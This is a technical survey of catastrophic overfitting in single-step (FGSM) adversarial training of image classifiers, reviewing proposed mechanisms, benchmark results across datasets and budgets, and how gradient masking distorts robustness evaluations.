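They reasoned that robust features are probably harder to learn, because ordinary training does not produce robust networks. A feature here is any property of an image that helps to predict its label, and it is robust if it still helps after the worst permitted perturbation. They suspected that the collapse is a shortcut that lets a network reach high accuracy with easy features instead of the harder, robust ones.

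### Images that carry their own label

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a fixed pattern $v(y)$ and added it to every image of that class:

$$\tilde x = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

Every entry of $v(y)$ is +1 or −1, so the pattern changes each pixel value by $\beta$. The patterns are coarse arrangements of light and dark areas that even a linear classifier can tell apart.

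FGSM training on plain CIFAR-10 did not collapse with budgets of 4/255 and 6/255. With the patterns added, the outcome depended on $\beta$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than the budget, clean and robust accuracy were about the same as on plain images. When $\beta$ was much larger, both accuracies were high, because the pattern alone was enough to classify the images robustly. When $\beta$ was close to the budget, training collapsed and robust accuracy dropped to zero.

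The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a larger network, and when the limit was on the perturbation's Euclidean length. Ten random patterns worked as well as the coarse ones. However, the patterns did not cause a collapse at every budget. Training did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and with the Euclidean limit, it collapsed at a length of 1.5 but not at 1. Training on plain images collapses at a length of about 2, so the patterns seem to lower the budget at which collapse already occurs.

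### Why the strength of the pattern matters

A case with two classes shows what is special about a pattern strength close to the budget. Let the classes be $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, with patterns $u$ and $-u$, and let a linear classifier use only the sign of

$$s(\tilde x) = \frac{1}{d}\,u^{\top}\tilde x = \frac{1}{d}\,u^{\top}x + y\beta .$$

The first term is the part of the original image that happens to resemble the pattern. Suppose that it always lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. The classifier is then correct on every clean image if $\beta > \gamma$. An attacker who changes each pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$ can move $s$ by up to $\varepsilon$, so the classifier is certain to withstand the attack only if

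$$\beta > \varepsilon + \gamma .$$

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved this for perturbations measured by Euclidean length, and the version here follows in the same way.

With $\varepsilon = 6/255$ and $\gamma = 3/255$, a network can classify all clean images correctly using a pattern of strength 4/255, but an attacker can erase that pattern. A pattern of strength 10/255 is enough for robust classification on its own. At 8/255, an attacker can weaken the pattern but not erase it. The pattern still carries information about the label, but a robust network also needs the content of the image. This intermediate range, from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \gamma$, roughly matches the strengths at which training collapsed, although on CIFAR-100 the collapse came with patterns slightly weaker than the budget.

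From their experiments, the researchers put together a chain of events:

1. To become robust, the network combines the easy pattern with harder features from the original image.
2. Combining them makes the network more non-linear, so the curvature of the loss rises.
3. The curvature makes FGSM fail, and nothing in training then requires robustness.
4. The network stops using the harder features and relies on the pattern alone.

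### Which features the network uses

To check the first and last steps, they trained networks with a pattern strength of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, then measured clean accuracy on three versions of the test set. One had the correct patterns, one had no patterns, and one had another class's pattern on every image.

| Training | Correct pattern | No pattern | Another class's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
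| Ordinary | almost perfect | no better than chance | close to zero |
| PGD | high | above chance | above chance, but reduced |
| FGSM, before the collapse | similar to PGD | similar to PGD | similar to PGD |
| FGSM, after the collapse | high | much lower than before | much lower than before |

The PGD-trained network used both the images and the patterns. It could classify images without patterns, but a wrong pattern caused it to misclassify some images. The FGSM-trained network behaved the same way until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to resemble the network with ordinary training. In a similar run, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy on the patterns alone jumped when it collapsed.

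These results support the first and last steps, but the last step explains little about the cause. Once FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations, FGSM training is close to ordinary training, and ordinary training on these images produces a network that uses only the pattern. The network would therefore lose the harder features regardless of why FGSM failed.

The FGSM perturbations clearly show gradient masking. Before the collapse, they resembled the added patterns, as expected for an attack on a network that uses those patterns. After the collapse, they resembled the patterns no more than random vectors do, even though the network now depended on the patterns almost completely.

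### Why the curvature rises

The second step matters most because it is meant to explain where the curvature comes from. In the first few epochs, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it jumped around epoch 8, together with accuracy on the training attack, and ended 100 times as high as under PGD.

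The collapse of FGSM training cannot have caused the early rise in curvature, because the rise came before the collapse and also occurred in PGD training, which did not fail. The collapse may well have caused much of the later explosion in curvature, however. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw the same two phases on plain CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the phases do not depend on the added patterns.

The curvature also depended on the strength of the pattern. With a budget of 6/255, it exploded only when the pattern's strength was 8/255. It rose and then stayed stable for a weak pattern of 2/255, and rose little for a strong one of 20/255.

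As a control, the researchers removed from each image everything that resembled any of the ten patterns, and then added the pattern for its class:

$$\tilde x^{\perp} = P(x) + \beta\, v(y).$$

Here $P$ projects the image onto the directions perpendicular to all the patterns. In the two-class example, this makes $\gamma$ zero, so the intermediate range disappears. The pattern alone is robust once $\beta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. None of the combinations of strength and budget from the main experiment caused a collapse on these images, and curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD training.

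They also measured how much a network had learned about the original images by training a logistic classifier on the outputs of its second-to-last layer to recognise plain CIFAR-10 images. For the PGD-trained network, the classifier's accuracy rose with the curvature. For the FGSM-trained network, accuracy rose at first and fell after the collapse, while the curvature remained high. With the perpendicular patterns, accuracy was low throughout.

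The control shows that the overlap between patterns and images matters. It is weaker evidence that combining features makes the loss curve, because removing the overlap also makes the task much easier. When the pattern is stronger than the budget, a linear classifier can solve the task robustly, and a network that learns something close to that classifier will have low curvature whether or not combining features causes curvature. A better control would keep the task hard while removing the need to combine the two kinds of features.

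### A task that requires both kinds of features

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also proved that some tasks require a robust classifier to be more complex than an accurate one. In their construction, each input consists of a real number and $p$ bits. The label is 1 if the number is above a threshold $\rho$ and 0 if it is below, so a linear classifier can be perfectly accurate. But about half of the inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold, so a small perturbation can move them to the other side.

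For these inputs, the bits provide a second clue. The label is 1 exactly when an odd number of bits in a hidden set of size $k$ are 1. If the classifier rounds the bits, a perturbation smaller than 0.5 cannot change them, so this clue is robust. For inputs between $2\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$ from the threshold, the bits give the wrong label. A robust classifier must therefore use the number when it is far from the threshold and the bits when it is close. No linear classifier can do this, and a polynomial needs degree at least $k$ to compute the rule for the bits.

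The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. It also concerns the classifier's complexity over all inputs, whereas FGSM fails because of curvature inside the small box around an image. The robust classifier in the proof is complex overall but gives the same answer everywhere in that box, so this kind of complexity need not harm FGSM. In trained networks, overall complexity may well go along with curvature inside the box, but that has to be tested by experiment.

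### Removing fine detail

Another possible cause is fine detail in the images. Any image is a sum of wave-like patterns, from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). CIFAR-10 contains many high-frequency features that predict the label but are not robust, because shrinking the photographs distorted their fine detail.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of CIFAR-10 before training. The table gives accuracies in percent.

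| Budget | Images | Robust, FGSM training | Robust, PGD training | Clean, FGSM training | Clean, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | original | 0.0 | 50.6 | 85.6 | 80.9 |
| 8/255 | filtered | 47.0 | 49.7 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| 16/255 | original | 0.0 | 29.2 | 76.3 | 68.0 |
| 16/255 | filtered | 0.0 | 28.4 | 78.6 | 66.9 |

At 8/255, removing just a few of the highest frequencies prevented the collapse, and FGSM training came within three points of PGD training. At 16/255, the filter made no difference, however much of the image it removed. An earlier method, which filters the signals inside the network instead of the images, also failed at 16/255, with 0.0% robust accuracy compared with 45.9% at 8/255.

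At the larger budget, FGSM training collapsed even on the filtered images, which still contained enough robust features for PGD training to reach 28.4%. Networks picking up non-robust fine detail therefore cannot explain the collapse at that budget. The added patterns are further evidence against this explanation, since they are coarse and still caused a collapse. High frequencies probably contribute to the collapse at 8/255, and removing them may only raise the largest safe budget, as a random start does.

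After the collapse on the images with added patterns, FGSM perturbations shifted from low to high frequencies. This shift looks more like a result of the distorted gradients than a sign that high frequencies caused the collapse, because the label information added to those images was coarse.

### One filter in a small network

The data influence the collapse through the network's weights, and in a very small network we can see which weights are responsible. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a one-layer, four-filter network on FGSM images with a budget of 10/255, and the responsible weights were those of a 3-by-3 filter that came to resemble an edge-detecting Laplace filter.

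A standard Laplace filter multiplies a pixel by 4 and subtracts its four neighbours. In a smooth area the result is close to zero. But suppose that every pixel also has independent random noise, uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which has variance $\varepsilon^2/3$. The noise in the filter's output has a standard deviation of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{4^2 + 4\cdot 1^2}{3}} \approx 2.6\,\varepsilon .$$

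The corresponding figure for a filter that averages the nine pixels is about $0.19\,\varepsilon$. The Laplace filter thus suppresses most of the image while amplifying the noise.

The edge-detecting filter kept its direction until the end of training, but it and the weights leading from it to the output grew much larger. The other filters did not grow in this way. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the edge-detecting filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

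This test directly shows that one filter caused nearly all of the local non-linearity in the finished network. It also shows that a collapse requires neither depth nor a large number of weights. It does not explain why FGSM training made that filter grow. The remaining three filters were not necessarily a good defence, because a network can have high alignment without being robust.

### Looking for the same thing in deep networks

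Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. He et al. later came closer. When they removed the first-layer filter whose output varied most over the training images, the collapsed ResNet-18 lost most of its accuracy on FGSM images. Removing the corresponding filter from a network that had not collapsed lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points. The collapsed network also had many first-layer filters whose output hardly varied.

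But removing the filter did not by itself restore the network's robustness. Accuracy under PGD stayed near zero until they trained the network further. It then recovered quickly, held for some epochs, and collapsed again. The filter was therefore essential for resisting the training attack, and removing it delayed the next collapse.

Lin and colleagues removed weights from several layers at once in a network that had collapsed during random-start FGSM training at 16/255. The largest singular values of its early layers, which measure how much a layer can amplify a signal, had nearly tripled. Removing small weights from the first five layers made hardly any difference. Removing the largest 10% of the weights in those layers cut FGSM accuracy by 22% and raised PGD accuracy to 2.65%. The same change to the later layers had less effect.

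Lin and colleagues concluded that large weights in the early layers form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which resist single-step attacks without making the network robust, and that dependence on these shortcuts triggers the collapse. The experiment supports the first claim much better than the second, because removing the weights produced only a very small recovery, to 2.65%, and was done long after the collapse. The shortcuts were also an imperfect defence, since the intact network classified only 26% of plain FGSM images correctly.

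They then designed a training method that disturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss, most strongly in the early layers, to keep stable shortcuts from forming. The method prevented the collapse. However, disturbing the weights this way also makes the loss flatter with respect to the weights in general, so the result does not show that the shortcuts caused the collapse.

### Features shared between classes

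Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, proposed a different account of what is lost. Some features belong to more than one class. Wheels, for example, help the network separate cars and trucks from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but not from each other. According to this account, the network first learns such shared features during adversarial training and later stops using them, because they also raise the scores of wrong classes and so make it hard to reduce the training loss further.

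To measure this, they multiplied each output of the second-to-last layer by the weight that connects it to a class score, giving a list of how much each feature contributes to that class. They averaged the lists over adversarial test images of each class, computed the cosine between the averages for every pair of classes, and added up the positive values. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so the score can be at most 90.

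In multi-step training at 8/255, the score fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. In single-step training, the score fell to 2.1 after the collapse. Wei and colleagues concluded that forgetting shared features is an underlying mechanism of both catastrophic overfitting and the slower decline in multi-step training.

For catastrophic overfitting, the evidence for this conclusion is three checkpoints from single-step training, with no intervention. Networks with ordinary training also have low scores, so a collapsed network that has gone back to something like ordinary training should have a low score too, whatever caused the collapse.

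Their theory does not fill the gap. It covers a linear model with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one. All features have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ when present. Minimising the adversarial loss gives the shared features a weight of zero when

$$\varepsilon > \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big),$$

even though a positive weight would make the classifier more reliable under attack. This is a plausible model of the slow decline. But FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly in this model, so single-step and multi-step training are the same, and a sudden collapse cannot occur.

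The theory also predicts that label smoothing helps a network keep shared features. Pan studied weight drift in networks with strong label smoothing, and they still collapsed. This does not refute the theory, since smoothing might only delay the loss of these features, but it does not support the idea that losing them triggers the collapse. For now, the score is better understood as a description of the result.

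### Collapse as a backdoor

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues offered another explanation in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern (a trigger) to some of the training images and labels them all as one class. The trained network classifies clean images normally but assigns that class to any image with the trigger. In a related technique, the owner of a set of images perturbs them all and keeps the correct labels. A network trained on these "unlearnable" images learns the perturbations and does badly on clean images.

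FGSM training also pairs altered images with their correct labels. Zhao and colleagues argue that after a collapse, the FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, and that the network classifies images by these triggers. Earlier work by He and colleagues found good evidence for part of this. When they computed a perturbation using a random label, their collapsed networks often predicted that label.

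Zhao and colleagues also tested whether remedies for backdoors work for the collapse. Whenever a network collapsed during random-start FGSM training at 16/255, they trained it on clean images for one epoch. When they adjusted all layers, all three runs ended with a robust network, although the collapse tended to return after such repairs. All three runs ended in collapse when they adjusted only the first few layers.

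Penalizing unusually large weights was a more lasting remedy. The penalty is small for most weights but grows exponentially once a weight differs from its layer's average size by more than about ten times that average. It raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 15.70%, and none of three runs collapsed. A standard penalty on all large weights did not prevent the loss of robustness. These results are consistent with the oversized filter in the small network and the large early weights that Lin and colleagues found.

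The best evidence for the comparison comes from applying the same penalty to unlearnable images without adversarial training. The table shows percent accuracy on clean test images.

| Strength of the added perturbations | Ordinary training | With the weight penalty | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50 | 86.71 | 86.95 |
| 6/255 | 10.05 | 86.48 | 86.89 |
| 8/255 | 9.85 | 46.57 | 86.32 |

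A penalty developed for the collapse thus almost completely solved the other problem at the two lower strengths. Both problems seem to involve a few unusually large weights that respond to small patterns. The penalty helped much less at 8/255, and Zhao and colleagues found that stronger perturbations need not produce such large weights.

Their direct test for triggers is less convincing. They kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and rewarded the network when new perturbations differed from it. Final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 0.00% to 14.76%, which they took as confirmation that class-specific triggers exist. But the reward, as written, depends on the weights only through the signs of the gradient, so it would have no effect on gradient descent. Their code may use something smoother than the formula. If so, the reward could act as another penalty on the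 gradients, and such penalties prevent the collapse without targeting triggers.

Other measurements don't fit well with the idea of class-specific triggers. In a stable network, the perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct, but after the collapse their distributions overlapped completely. Perturbations for images of the same class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers are only a small part of each perturbation, which is possible but makes the claim harder to test.

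The order of events is another difficulty. An ordinary trigger is in the training data from the start, but here the network's own gradients have to produce it, so something must first change them so that they no longer point to harmful perturbations. In He and colleagues' runs, the share of images for which the network predicted the random label grew gradually as training continued after the collapse, when robustness to PGD was already gone. Much of the trigger-like behaviour therefore seems to develop after robustness is lost.

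Zhao and colleagues leave open whether one could extract the triggers and use them to cause a collapse on purpose, which would be a much stronger test. The patterns that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 come close to this test because they are fixed for each class and did cause a collapse. But the FGSM perturbations stopped resembling those patterns once the network had collapsed, so any feature the network recognised in its own perturbations was not the pattern that had caused the collapse.

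## Benchmarks of the repaired methods

Researchers have not settled what causes catastrophic overfitting, but they have proposed many training methods to prevent it. Judging how well these methods work requires strong attacks and the same training conditions for each, because a weak attack or a better network can make any method look good.

### What earlier comparisons left uncontrolled

RobustBench, the most widely used leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks trained networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The attack is the same for every entry, but Pan and Yao point out that the networks differ in architecture, length of training, optimiser and data augmentation. Leading entries also increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. A high rank therefore does not show that the training method itself is better.

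Researchers studying single-step methods often test rival methods under their own settings, which can change a score considerably. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.54% accuracy for N-FGSM under AutoAttack, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Pan and Yao measured 47.77% with the same architecture, data and budget. This 3.2-point difference is larger than the 2.7-point gap between N-FGSM and the best method in Pan and Yao's comparison.

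### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026. They rewrote about twenty methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs with perturbations of up to 8/255, repeating the training with random seeds 0, 1 and 2. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant, PreActResNet-18, for Tiny ImageNet. All methods share the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, data augmentation and label smoothing, and none may use extra images.

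Before training, they set aside 1,000 training images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from Tiny ImageNet. They track PGD-10 accuracy on these images during training and keep the checkpoint where it is highest. They then test that checkpoint with longer PGD attacks, AutoAttack and the constraint-relaxation (CR) attack.

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the CR attack, which targets one wrong class at a time and lets the perturbation temporarily exceed its budget. The attack takes up to 150 steps per class and halves the step size every 30 steps. In the first ten steps of each block of 30, the perturbation may exceed the budget by up to one step size. At the twentieth step, the attack briefly sets the limit below the budget to bring the perturbation back within it. After every step, it clips a copy of the image to the true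 budget and checks whether the copy fools the network.

On 95 of 105 RobustBench models, the CR attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack, using about one thirty-eighth as many forward passes. However, CR follows gradients at every step, so gradient masking can weaken it. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients.

### Scores on CIFAR-10

Pan later used the same protocol to test his guarded method, which resets the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out images drops. The table compares his results with the benchmark's results for other methods. The entries are average accuracies in percent, with standard deviations across seeds for AutoAttack.

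| Training method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 42.49 | 37.28 ± 0.30 |
| FGSM with a random start | 48.27 | 43.09 ± 5.33 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07 | 47.77 ± 0.41 |
| GradAlign | 52.87 | 47.99 ± 0.62 |
| LIET | 55.97 | 49.99 ± 0.15 |
| Guarded method | 54.63 | 50.45 ± 0.20 |
| PGD | 46.31 | 44.33 ± 0.08 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.17 | 50.49 ± 0.15 |

LIET and the guarded method come within about half a point of PGD training with averaged weights. LIET took 2,605 seconds to train and PGD took 7,027, while the guarded method takes about half as long as PGD. At this budget and on this dataset, the best single-step methods have therefore nearly closed the gap with PGD.

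Pan and Yao conclude that some single-step methods can surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD score is used for comparison. The plain PGD score seems to come from networks trained without weight averaging, while the single-step networks used it. Averaging alone raised the PGD score by 6.2 points, and no single-step method in the benchmark beat PGD training with averaging on CIFAR-10.

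The methods' ranking also depends on the attack. LIET is 1.8 points ahead of PGD training with averaged weights under 50-step PGD, but half a point behind under AutoAttack. The difference between the two attacks is much larger for SSAT, the method by Kim, Lee and Lee that searches for the shortest harmful step. Its accuracy falls from 51.46% under 50-step PGD to 38.33% under AutoAttack.

### Why plain FGSM training does not score zero

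Plain FGSM training normally ends with no robustness at this budget, but it scores 37.28% here because the benchmark selects checkpoints by their PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. That accuracy drops sharply when training collapses, so the selected checkpoint comes from before the drop. Averaging the weights also helps, because the averaged weights often collapse later or not at all.

The score therefore measures how robust the network became before training failed. Much of the training after that is wasted, which is probably why the network classifies only 69.17% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.59% for N-FGSM.

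The rule does not help if a collapsed network still resists PGD-10. When Pan ran his method without resets, two of the four runs kept collapsed networks. Both networks were about 92.5% accurate on clean images but about 7.5% accurate under AutoAttack. The other two runs reached about 50.7% under AutoAttack, so the average of 29.1% is far from the result of any single run.

### Averages that hide collapses

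ELLE, a method that penalises departures from a locally linear loss, has an average AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points across three seeds. Suppose that two runs scored $a$ and the third scored $b$. The mean and the sample standard deviation are then

$$\frac{2a+b}{3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{3}} .$$

Solving for the two scores gives about 47% for the successful runs and 3% for the third. The same calculation for the other attacks puts the third run at about 47% under PGD-10, 37% under 50-step PGD and 25% under the CR attack. These figures are estimates because the two successful runs may not have scored exactly the same. They would explain why the third run's network passed the checkpoint rule, and they suggest that gradient masking also weakened the CR attack.

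N-AAER, which penalises adversarial images that have a lower loss than the originals, scores 47.38 ± 0.18% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, it scores 8.74 ± 11.65% in the table that Pan compiled from the benchmark's released results. The spread is larger than the mean, which implies that at least one run ended close to zero. Pan and Yao's paper does not show this failure because its Tiny ImageNet table omits N-AAER.

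### CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

Some methods that do well on CIFAR-10 fail when there are more classes. The table shows average AutoAttack accuracy in percent, again at 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| GAT | 49.15 | 22.06 | 11.33 |
| FGSM-PCO | 48.52 | 19.97 | 11.24 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
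| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| Guarded method | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

NuAT was the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10 in the original benchmark, but it was less robust than plain FGSM training on the other two datasets. GAT and FGSM-PCO were also less robust than plain FGSM on Tiny ImageNet, although they classified far more clean images correctly. Pan and Yao write that the ranking of methods is broadly the same across datasets, which is true of LIET and N-FGSM but hardly of NuAT, GAT and FGSM-PCO.

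At least part of the problem is tuning. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, measured over a whole batch, and Pan's method includes a similar penalty. At the strength he used for CIFAR-10, his method scored only 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny ImageNet. Reducing the penalty to about a third or a quarter of that strength produced the much higher scores in the table. A poor score under uniform settings may be due to the settings as much as the method, but finding better settings takes extra training runs, which use up some of the computation that single-step training is supposed to save.

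The guarded method's results on these two datasets don't show whether resets work, because training never triggered a reset of the weights there. Pan also compared penalty strengths by their AutoAttack accuracy. Picking the best of several scores tends to make a method look slightly better than it is, and his method's lead over LIET is only 0.5 to 0.6 points.

### Removing label information

LIET, from Pan, Tang, Li and Yao's 2025 paper *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, tries to stop networks from using the perturbation to identify the true label. They found that after a collapse, a perturbation computed on one input, such as a plain grey image, can make the network assign the intended class to other images too. During training, LIET computes such a perturbation for each class. It randomly adds or subtracts the perturbation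 for an image's class, then takes the FGSM step from the resulting image. The method also smooths the labels and penalises differences between the outputs on clean and altered images. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, LIET reached 50.01% under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to the 50.26% of PGD training with averaged weights. But label information transferred clearly only at 16/255, and their measures of it were close to chance at 8/255. The output penalty may therefore account for much of LIET's score at 8/255.

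### Weaker attacks on uncertain images

Zhao and colleagues instead adjust the attack to each image. They divided training batches into four groups by the network's confidence and doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training stayed stable when this was the most confident group but tended to collapse when it was the least confident, which was mostly misclassified images. Their method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG), therefore gives the least confident images a budget of 4/255 and the most confident ones 12/255. With the default settings, each of these two budgets applies to about eight images in a batch of 128. For misclassified images, DDG also changes the training target to favour the true class and count against the most likely wrong one. A further penalty keeps the network's outputs similar before and after the attack step.

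On CIFAR-10, DDG reached 59.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 55.41% for TDAT, the method it builds on. Nearly all of this improvement disappeared under AutoAttack, where DDG scored 48.08% and TDAT 48.06%, although the network did not collapse. Two older single-step methods, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-PGK, did slightly better under AutoAttack, at 48.60% and 48.94%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sharper class boundaries make it harder for PGD to push an image towards wrong classes in general, but leave an easy path to one particular class. The C&W attack, which looks for the easiest wrong class, lowered DDG's accuracy to 49.86%. Since C&W also uses gradients, DDG seems to make the gradient of the usual training loss less useful without hiding adversarial examples from every gradient-based attack. Zhao and colleagues do not report how the results vary across seeds.

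### Larger budgets

The benchmark covers only one budget, and several methods that prevent the collapse at 8/255 fail at 16/255. The LIET evaluation tested both on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | 49.73% | 0.11% |
| NuAT | 50.04% | 0.13% |
| N-FGSM | 47.97% | 22.50% |
| LIET | 50.01% | 25.22% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.26% | 25.09% |

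A ranking at 8/255 therefore does not predict which methods will stay robust at 16/255. Like random starts before them, FGSM-PGI and NuAT seem to have raised the largest perturbation size at which single-step training works, without removing the limit.

### Other kinds of images

All three benchmark datasets contain small photographs of everyday things. Teymourian and colleagues also trained networks on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with finer textures, using the same budget of 8/255. Their PreActResNet-18 networks had the following average accuracies under AutoAttack, over three seeds:

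| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.42% |
| GradAlign | 0.77% |
| AAER | 1.89% |
| N-FGSM | 1.90% |
| ELLE | 34.60% |
| SORA | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.70% |

Three methods designed to prevent the collapse thus lost nearly all their robustness. Even SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' own method, was 15 points behind 10-step PGD. They tried to tune the other methods for PathMNIST, but either found no settings that worked or found ones that made the method much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. They argue that repeated tuning on a few standard datasets can create an illusion of progress.

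Some medical images are easier. On TissueMNIST, N-FGSM reached 48.15%, nearly the same as 10-step PGD's 48.56%. The same type of network can also collapse on one dataset but not another. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small Vision Transformer, a classifier built from attention layers, with plain FGSM. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was about 25.4% under both FGSM and PGD-10, so it had not collapsed. On PathMNIST, its accuracy was 82.40% under FGSM but 8.15% under PGD-10.

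Evidence on larger images is limited. Teymourian and colleagues ran each method once on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, SORA reached 18.56% accuracy, N-FGSM 15.52% and plain FGSM 0.00%.

### Few seeds and overlapping authors

Pan and Yao are both authors of the benchmark, the CR attack and LIET, and Pan is also an author of the guarded method. They have published their code, and nothing in the results suggests that they favoured their own methods. But researchers usually know best how to tune the methods they designed, and small differences in tuning could outweigh a lead of half a point. Teymourian and colleagues are a separate group, but their comparison does not include LIET, and they also have a method to promote.

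The small number of runs limits what anyone can conclude about collapses. If each run collapses independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no collapse in four runs is $(1-p)^4$. This chance stays above 5% as long as

$$p < 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53 .$$

This is the source of Pan's 53% bound for the guarded method. With three runs, the usual number in the benchmark, the bound is 63%. Bringing it below 10% would take 29 runs without a collapse.

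## What a robustness evaluation must include

Robust accuracy measured with one attack is an upper bound on the true value, because another attack within the same perturbation limit may fool the network on more images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, since an attacker needs only one that works.

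The bound can be especially loose for the training attack, since robust and degenerate networks can both resist it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore advises against testing only with the training attack, even if it was the strongest one known before training began.

High accuracy under FGSM can even be a bad sign. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Gomes measured 35.0% accuracy under FGSM for a PGD-trained network and 73.0% for an FGSM-trained network that had lost all its robustness. Ranking the two by FGSM accuracy would put the non-robust network first.

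### Five warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The researchers listed five signs of masking:

1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not reach 100% success.
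4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

None of these should happen if the white-box attack works properly. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, and a larger perturbation limit allows every image that a smaller one does. With no limit, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so the model can't tell them apart.

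The degenerate one-pixel model shows why masking produces such results. Its loss is high only for large negative changes, but its slope at the original image is positive. Starting from the original image, PGD gets stuck nearby at a loss of 0.06, and FGSM never finds a loss above 0.07 at any step size within the budget. R+FGSM reaches 3.0 if its random first step is negative, so a single-step attack can beat an iterative one. An attack transferred from a model with a negative slope would also reach 3.0.

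Random sampling works well on this model too. With two classes, the model makes a mistake when its loss exceeds $\ln 2$, which happens for every change below about −2.56. These changes make up 34% of the permitted range, so at least one of ten random points causes a mistake about 98% of the time.

Random sampling is much weaker on real images. For any pattern of +1s and −1s over $d$ pixel values, a perturbation drawn uniformly from the box typically moves only $1/\sqrt{3d}$ as far along the pattern as one that follows it exactly. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, this is 1/96. Even the best of 100,000 random perturbations usually moves less than 5% as far. If random sampling succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, the gradients are clearly misleading, but its failure is only weak evidence of robustness.

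### Masked networks without the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. Most of the defences they broke masked gradients by design, for example with random or non-differentiable operations, whereas a network trained on single-step attacks learns to mislead the attack. Gomes tested two such networks and a published defence, Adversarial Interpolation. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. SPSA is the attack that estimates slopes without using gradients.

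| Attack | FGSM-trained at 8/255, collapsed | FGSM-trained at 16/255 | Adversarial Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 57.5 | 88.5 | 74.5 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.5 |
| SPSA, 8/255 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73.0 |
| PGD, no limit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 |

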